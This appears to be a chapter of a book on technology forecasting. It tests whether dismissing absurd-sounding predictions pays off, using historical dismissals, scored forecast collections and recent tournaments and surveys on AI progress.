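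Someone who merely hopes that new technology will end poverty or cure other people's diseases is more like the subjects who judged news about leukaemia, who showed no bias. That result weakens the common charge that people believe in a wonderful future because it would be wonderful. The charge is more plausible against someone who has built a reputation on predicting that future. The man with the nerve disease is hard to predict. If he thinks of a cure as a gain, the experiments with prizes suggest he may be realistic or even gloomy about it. If he thinks of it as an escape from a frightening decline, the experiments with shocks and the study of Huntington's disease suggest he will be too hopeful. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and he may switch between them.

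The woman who has spent ten years preparing for a catastrophe has conflicting motives. Her fear gives her a motive to think the catastrophe unlikely, just as people in Amsterdam tended to miss the tilt that meant a possible shock, but her ten years of work give her a motive to think it likely. None of the experiments shows which motive would be stronger, so an onlooker can't tell which way she is biased just from what she has at stake. Because of solution aversion, even a man with nothing to fear from machines in laboratories may reject the forecast if everyone he hears it from also wants the state to take over the laboratories.

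Small biases might also grow over time. In Thaler's political experiment, the odds for welcome and unwelcome messages differed by a factor of about 1.45, roughly what would happen if a wish multiplied a person's odds by 1.2 and a fear divided them by 1.2. Suppose the engineer and the chemist both start at 50 per cent and read ten reports that contain no real information, and each report shifts the engineer's odds up and the chemist's down by a factor of 1.2. The engineer would end at about 86 per cent and the chemist at about 14, although neither had misjudged any single report by more than 5 points. Thaler's subjects saw only one message on each question, so his experiment can't show whether the bias repeats with each new report or fades once people have settled on the answer they prefer.

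## The record of past technology forecasts

Researchers who reviewed old collections of technology forecasts have mostly found that a little under half came true. Individual records vary much more. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was right about nearly half of his difficult predictions, while some professional futurists were right less than one time in ten. But nobody seems to have scored a collection of claims that people laughed at when they first heard them. Without that, researchers can't measure how often the absurdity heuristic fails, because the famous anecdotes on both sides don't provide a failure rate.

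### Three dismissals

In the magazine The Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first flight, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that the materials and engines of his day could make a useful flying machine. But he thought people would quite likely discover natural forces in the 20th century that would carry them between continents faster than any bird. Many people remember him for calling heavier-than-air flight "utterly impossible" just before the Wrights flew, which is a stronger claim than he made in the article.

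One of his arguments concerned scale. If an engineer doubles a machine's length, width and height, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out a machine big enough to carry one man. By then it was clear that known physics allowed flight. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before his death in 1896, and that year Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-driven model flew more than half a mile.

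Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in September 1933. According to The Times, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The Times paraphrased him, and other newspapers printed the remark in the first person with different wording, so only the gist and the word "moonshine" are certain. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. He was right that these experiments use far more energy than they release, because nearly all the protons miss.

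The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon realized that a neutron chain reaction might get around the difficulty. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions would double at every step. Nobody in 1933 knew of an element that would sustain such a chain. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find evidence that uranium splits until December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. When Rutherford spoke, known physics didn't rule out atomic power, but it couldn't show that it would work. People still quote his forecast because uranium turned out to sustain a chain reaction.

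Lee de Forest was tried for fraud in 1913 over his forecast that radio would carry speech across the Atlantic. Most readers know the wording of the charge from later books about radio, so it is less certain than the wording of Newcomb's printed essay. Marconi's company was already sending Morse code across the Atlantic, and experimenters had sent speech over shorter distances. Transatlantic speech was physically possible, but engineers lacked enough amplification. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his business associates. In 1915, engineers at the telephone company AT&T sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. The accusers were wrong about the technology but at least partly right about the people selling shares in it.

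### Two visions that failed

Equally distinguished people have erred as badly in the other direction. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He was predicting their abilities and did not expect them to put everyone out of a job. By 1985 no machine could clean an ordinary house or run a company.

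In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published a plan for space settlements that gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first one, which would house 10,000 people. Half a century later, no space station has held more than about a dozen people at once. O'Neill had tried to learn from other people's mistakes by distrusting whatever had recently risen a lot and backing fields he thought others underrated. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, describes this method as an attempt to buy low and sell high. Luu still found that few of O'Neill's predictions whose dates had passed had come true.

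Simon's machines and O'Neill's settlements broke no known law of physics, and neither did aeroplanes, so nobody could have used physics to tell the two failed forecasts from the successful ones.

### Why famous mistakes give no base rate

Lists like these suffer from the same selection effect as Yudkowsky's examples. Dismissed claims seem always to come true in a list of foolish dismissals and never in a list of failed visions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, noticed that most arguments he had seen on the subject cited either a few forecasts that look prescient, to show that long-range forecasting is feasible, or a few that failed badly, to show that it is hopeless.

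Organisations can do the same with their own records. In 1964 the research institute RAND asked 82 experts about the future using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the predictions came true and mentions artificial organs. The word "many" doesn't give a success rate, and the experts also considered the control of gravity, which has not been achieved.

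These lists also include mainly the mistakes of eminent scoffers, because nobody recorded what ordinary people thought of new inventions. Readers may conclude that experts are especially bad at judging new technology, even though the lists offer no comparison with non-experts. People also tend to drop qualifications when they retell a forecast, as happened with Newcomb's. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites the doubts of Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, as an example of experts underestimating computers. Olsen is supposed to have said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a computer that would run the house, which few people want even now.

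### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Measuring how often forecasts come true requires a complete list made before the outcomes were known. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each innovation separately on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 5 meant one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. An innovation counted as a success if its average rating was 2 or lower.

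*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent succeeded by that rule. The judges differed greatly over how many had come true, and disagreed most about vaguely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later graded the same hundred forecasts alone. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close, so a grader who accepted near misses could have reported 74 per cent.

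Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which Muehlhauser, after considering milder readings, took to mean that they expected that share of the innovations to arrive. Suppose they gave every item a 90 per cent chance. With 45 successes and 55 failures, their average penalty under the logarithmic score would be 1.31, nearly twice the 0.69 for giving every item 50 per cent. A sceptic would also have done worse than 0.69, with a penalty of 1.09 for giving every item 10 per cent or 2.08 for giving every item 1 per cent.

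But few people scoffed at most of the list. Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a review from the period, called the book "deliberately undramatic" and mentioned home computers and cheap battery-powered televisions among the developments the book treated as probable. The four innovations that Albright's judges rated highest were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Lasers and communications satellites already existed in 1967, so those forecasts were about wider use and falling cost.

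Two of the four lowest-rated innovations concerned human hibernation, which sounded strange then and still does. Another was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and digging. This sounds absurd today but was less so in 1967, when the American government had a programme to develop it and had already blasted a crater about 100 metres deep in Nevada. Readers who rely on their present sense of the absurd to decide which old forecasts were strange at the time will therefore misclassify some of them.

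### The strange lists nobody has scored

The same book has two shorter lists that would make a better test. One contains 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener gave these roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser converts to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. The other contains ten possibilities they considered far-out. Albright's panel and Hines graded only the hundred likely innovations, and nobody else appears to have published grades for the shorter lists.

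Counting how many of the forecasts came true would not take much work, and we can interpret the count using the break-even rate of about 15 per cent worked out in an earlier chapter. A scoffer who gave each of the 25 items a 1 per cent chance would beat the person who said "I don't know" only if three or fewer came true by 2000. On the list of ten, the scoffer would win only if at most one did.

The scoffer would probably do well. The list of 25 includes true artificial intelligence, room-temperature superconductors, suspended animation lasting years, and growing foetuses in a laboratory. None of these existed in 2000. The far-out list includes antigravity, interstellar travel and the routine use of extrasensory perception. But these are examples, not a full count, and any panel would disagree about a few of the remaining items. For example, whether effective treatment for most mental illnesses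 had arrived by 2000 depends heavily on what "effective" and "most" mean.

### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* is the nearest thing to a published score for strange forecasts. It describes a project that he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He wanted forecasters who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right, and chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Karnofsky had a stake in the result, since critics of his own claims about AI had cited the poor record of futurists, but he did not pick the three for having good or bad records.

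Arb gathered about a third of the writers' non-fiction and extracted every prediction it could find about technology and its effects. It marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). A rating of 4 meant the prediction went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed. Karnofsky reports results for predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally assumed the author's average time horizon for them.

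Asimov made a difficult and correct prediction in 1964 that people in 2014 would also use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. That same year he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. The table separates predictions rated 4 or 5 from the rest and omits ambiguous ones.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
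| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Asimov, other | 13 | 18 | 42% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| Clarke, other | 115 | 138 | 45% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Heinlein, other | 18 | 25 | 42% |
| All three, difficult | 25 | 37 | 40% |
| All three, other | 146 | 181 | 45% |

Difficult predictions made up 14.6 per cent of the 171 correct predictions and 17.0 per cent of the 218 incorrect ones. This gives difficulty a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.86, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent only to 46. In the earlier invented example of long-range forecasts, strangeness had a ratio of 0.56. If difficulty is a fair stand-in for strangeness, a listener should have given strangeness very little weight in judging these predictions.

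Difficulty is only a partial stand-in for absurdity. A forecast can be oddly detailed without sounding absurd, and Arb could rate a prediction 4 even if nobody had laughed at it. The scorers also knew how things had turned out. Hindsight bias would make correct predictions look more obvious than they were, so some strange ones that came true may have received low difficulty ratings. Karnofsky thought this had happened to Clarke's 1964 forecast that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, which Arb lowered from a 4 to a 3. Correcting such errors would move the ratio closer to 1, or even above it.

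The three writers' results also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Difficult predictions did slightly better than easy ones for Asimov and Clarke but far worse for Heinlein, who, as Karnofsky puts it, made a lot of outlandish forecasts about space travel. Heinlein's more ordinary forecasts came true as often as Asimov's, so a reader could hardly have predicted this difference from them. Someone can be good at forecasting familiar things and bad at forecasting strange ones, so judging their strange forecasts requires a record of earlier strange forecasts.

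Seventeen difficult predictions are a small sample, and other graders might mark them differently. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score predictions from one Asimov article. The model gave the same mark as Arb to seven of the ten predictions both found, and was generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to the model to bring its marks closer to Arb's, so fully independent graders might agree less.

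### Professional futurists

Luu found much lower accuracy. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew. Ray Kurzweil was right 7 per cent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Most predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were too vague to score. Luu found few testable predictions by the architect Buckminster Fuller, who expected people to travel by radio one day, and none had come true.

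Everyone on that list did badly, so Luu added people he remembered as having done well, and he says this part of the sample could be biased. The software engineer Steve Yegge got half of his predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mostly by betting against other people's rash forecasts and predicting very little change. Luu thought the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors, while the worse ones applied a few big ideas to everything.

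The grader's effect on the score is clearest with Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, for a total of 86 per cent. Luu got his 7 per cent by checking the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited. That gap is too large to come from honest disagreement about a few borderline cases, so the two men must have had very different ideas of what counts as correct.

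Karnofsky describes assessments by others that fall in between. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. His predictions about 2019, made at the same time, were less accurate. Of these, 52 per cent were flatly false, and failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one.

Luu traces many of the failures to the habit of assuming that progress will accelerate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and growth since 1950 had been roughly steady or slowing. Kurzweil had rounded the gain up and then assumed it would accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the predicted date from 2011 to 2029.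 People in the experiments on exponential growth made the opposite error, continuing a series that really was exponential too slowly.

### Larger collections

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by many Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, although people who reject radical claims often feel that expecting things to stay the same is the cautious choice. This is limited evidence about absurd-sounding forecasts, because the predictions of change included dull improvements as well as startling ones.

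Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numbers did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. However, experts' forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. The team concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If that is right, a chemist's opinion on whether machines could ever do her research deserves more weight than her opinion on whether they will do it by 2045.

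Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the forecast. This seems to conflict with the findings of Fye's team and Luu, but the three compared different things. Wise compared people with more and less expertise, Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods, and Luu compared a few people he had chosen partly for their success. None of them had experts and laypeople answer the same questions at the same time, which would be the way to settle the matter.

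Carie Mullins, a member of that team, later studied only long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports chosen by Open Philanthropy, including *The Year 2000* and RAND's 1964 study. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000, the event could happen at any time from about 1990 to 2010. Simon's forecast would have counted as correct if it had come true by 1991.

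Mullins could check only 435 of the forecasts. Every method beat an uninformed guess, and forecasts based on trends beat expert opinion again. This time, forecasts made more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those made ten years ahead. Muehlhauser, for whom she did the work, was not convinced by her standard for an uninformed guess. For many forecasts, nobody knows how often a random guess would be right. If a question asks whether a president will still be in office on some date, a coin toss is right half the time, but there is no such figure for "there will be settlements on the Moon".

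Under her rules, a forecast's exact wording can also decide whether it counts as correct. Flying cars are a standing joke about bad forecasts, but the claim that they will *exist* by 2010 counts as having come true because engineers have built some, while the claim that they will be *commonplace* by then does not.

After reviewing this literature, Muehlhauser said he had not found a study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the main problems. Few forecasters had stated probabilities, few had reason to expect that anyone would check, and many had been too vague. Vagueness probably affects radical claims most. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and was off by only about 4 per cent. A 1964 forecast that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did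 well only on IQ tests would count. Scorers have to drop forecasts like that, so the forecasts they score include fewer strange claims than forecasters actually made.

### The hit rates and the 15 per cent threshold

These are the hit rates to set against the scoffer's break-even rate of about 15 per cent.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Share correct | Strange when made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | Albright | About 45% | A minority |
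| The same hundred | Hines | 49% | A minority |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | Under 50% | Mixed |
| Asimov, difficult predictions | Arb | 48% | Many |
| Clarke, difficult predictions | Arb | 58% | Many |
| Heinlein, difficult predictions | Arb | 6% | Most |
| Dixon | Luu | 10% | Mixed |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 7% | Many |
| Kaku | Luu | 3% | Many |

The last column is a rough judgement, since no scorer recorded how people reacted to each forecast at the time. Karnofsky sees a recurring pattern in figures like those in the upper rows, where people get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. He thinks critics wrongly treat the overconfidence as proof that the forecasters knew nothing. This is a fair point about Kahn and Wiener, but it fits Heinlein and Luu's futurists much less well.

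Asimov's and Clarke's predictions give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the absurdity heuristic did worse than "I don't know". Someone who had given each of their difficult predictions a 1 per cent chance would have done very badly. But the same person would have been right to dismiss Heinlein's predictions and, by Luu's grading, those of Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon. So the record doesn't show whether dismissing predictions that sound absurd is a good policy in general.

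These collections contain forecasts from people who had thought about technology and were willing to put their claims in print. They include hardly any of the radical claims made by cranks, swindlers and people with a passing fancy, which were far more numerous. The share of all dismissed claims that came true may therefore have been well under the 15 per cent threshold, even if the share for Asimov's forecasts was far above it. For a claim with serious advocates, the collections are a better guide than the full set of dismissed claims, but they don't show how to tell in advance whether an advocate's record will be more like Asimov's or Heinlein's.

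### Too much change or too little

The failed forecasts in these collections tend to predict too much change. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), Kay revisited Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and noted that undersea colonies and ocean mining had not arrived. He argued that anyone writing in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of progress would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, but too little in electronics. Kay also pointed out that some things, such as automated department stores, were technically feasible but failed to arrive because people didn't want them.

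Two studies, one by Fye and colleagues and one by Mullins, seem to contradict this, because both found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But an analyst can measure that error only for events that have happened. Human hibernation, which was expected by 2000, still hasn't happened, so the average leaves it out, although it is the worst kind of overestimate. If analysts could include such events, the balance would shift towards predictions that were too early.

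Electronics stands out in other studies as well. Albright's judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not tell why from their data. Albright attributed the difference to decades of steadily falling costs in computing. Cheaper parts made it cheaper to invent new things with them and let more people learn how, which kept costs falling.

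Both enthusiasts and sceptics can draw the wrong lesson from this. An enthusiast who has watched computers improve may expect transport or medicine to improve at the same rate. Kay suspected that electronics had misled people into exaggerating how fast the whole world was changing. A sceptic who remembers the forecasts of undersea cities may be too hard on a forecast about computing, where the record is much better. But even within computing, the success of forecasts such as the wide use of computers in business is weak evidence for a forecast as sweeping as Simon's.

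## AI forecasts scored against what happened

Few forecasters in the old collections gave probabilities, so scorers could only count correct predictions and argue about what the wording meant. Since 2022, researchers have gathered forecasts about AI that come with numbers, dates and rules for deciding who was right. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve at difficult tests more slowly than it did, though some enthusiasts made the opposite mistake. The scores are a good measure of how large the errors were, but much weaker evidence of why forecasters made them.

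### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest were mostly experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then debated them online with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another debate, after which everyone forecast again. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that the organisers wanted participants both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. Participants typically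 spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

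| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Under the logarithmic score, these probabilities give the superforecasters an average penalty of 2.60 and the experts 1.55. Someone who had no idea and said 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.69. Both groups therefore did worse on these questions than if they had known nothing and said so, which Yudkowsky claimed is true of people who dismiss absurd-sounding futures.

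But four questions are a small sample, and they overlap. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. If all four results reflect one fact, that language models improved quickly, the factor is closer to 3.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and guessed much too low. In his follow-up contest they guessed too low again, and AI experts guessed lower still. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group has always been more accurate about AI.

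### Too hopeful about clean energy

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, which doesn't fit a simple aversion to new technology, since that should lead people to underestimate all of it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Their forecasts were further off for machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air. Those machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

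These errors are evidence against a general resistance to new technology, but they don't show that strangeness had no effect. Cheaper hydrogen is an ordinary hope, and governments have published targets for it, but the same forecasters may have found it far-fetched that a machine could match the world's best young mathematicians. Hope might explain the climate forecasts, though Thaler's subjects showed no bias towards good news about children with leukaemia.

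The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all four AI questions and on both climate questions. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate, and over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

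Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. So expecting little change worked well for much of the tournament, but someone who expected it on every question would have been badly wrong about AI, even without any special prejudice against it.

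In the tournament's data, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so those who underestimated AI on the benchmarks are not necessarily underestimating its dangers. Some of the remaining questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

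### A panel that forecasts every month

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and might have done better had they seen what followed. Another of the institute's projects, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to check this. It surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

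In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The experts disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

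A reader of that report pointed out that the test contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Luck could account for some of the jump, since a model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about one time in twenty. Even so, the forecast for 2030 now looks much too low.

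The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

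The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would take it from 1.5 hours to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have suspected, reasonably, that the recent pace wouldn't last, but within weeks a single model almost reached the horizon they had forecast.

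Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows how opinions had changed since the summer of 2025. Panellists used a scale of importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which places electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Experts now give a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

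An upward revision doesn't prove that the earlier view was biased. People who use evidence well can't predict which way they will revise next, so their revisions should average about zero over many surveys. If the panel kept moving in one direction for years, it would be reacting too slowly. Over a single nine-month interval, 15 per cent of participants moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one, but one interval isn't enough to show whether the panel is reacting too slowly.

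The median expert still puts artificial general intelligence a long way off. The survey defined it as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

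### Scores from the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with what had happened since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He estimated that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

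He predicted faster progress than most of the panel did, but actual progress was often faster still. For FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, he predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he gives a best score of 53 per cent at the end of 2025, well above the 33 per cent for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time. Both figures are at least as high as the panel's median forecast for 2030.

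The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians haven't finished checking it, and Todd thinks that could take years. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, so his penalty is 2.66 if the proof holds.

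Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Todd also had a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the hype. The comparison favors his view, but he also published the forecasts he got wrong, and most of the numbers are easy to check.

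### The enthusiasts' survey

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited its followers to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the answers of the 421 participants, who were unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of such machines leading to something as bad as human extinction above 10 per cent. Many had worked in AI for five years or less.

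| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
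| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high on one benchmark, too low on two and nearly exact on two. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. On each benchmark, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges did contain it, so respondents had a good sense of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58 per cent of the ranges contained the answer.

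The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. By contrast, respondents expected public concern about AI to rise several times more than it did, perhaps because people who think about AI every day overestimate how much others think about it.

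The forecasts about AI's dangers were less accurate. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. Respondents gave 60 per cent for computer security, 65 per cent for models acting on their own and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that models could give a novice real help towards such a weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average penalty is 0.72, about the same as for forecasting 50 per cent on each question.

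OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the highest known FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median forecast was roughly 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards. These respondents slightly overreacted to impressive news, an error typical of enthusiasts.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that it may be naive to infer from the survey's success on benchmarks that its median date of 2030 for human-level machines is also on track. Respondents who expected those machines after 2030 scored as well as those who expected them sooner. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and differ by decades about when human-level machines will arrive, so accuracy about the scores is little evidence of accuracy about the date.

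### A scenario with dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a radical scenario with unusually exact dates, in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

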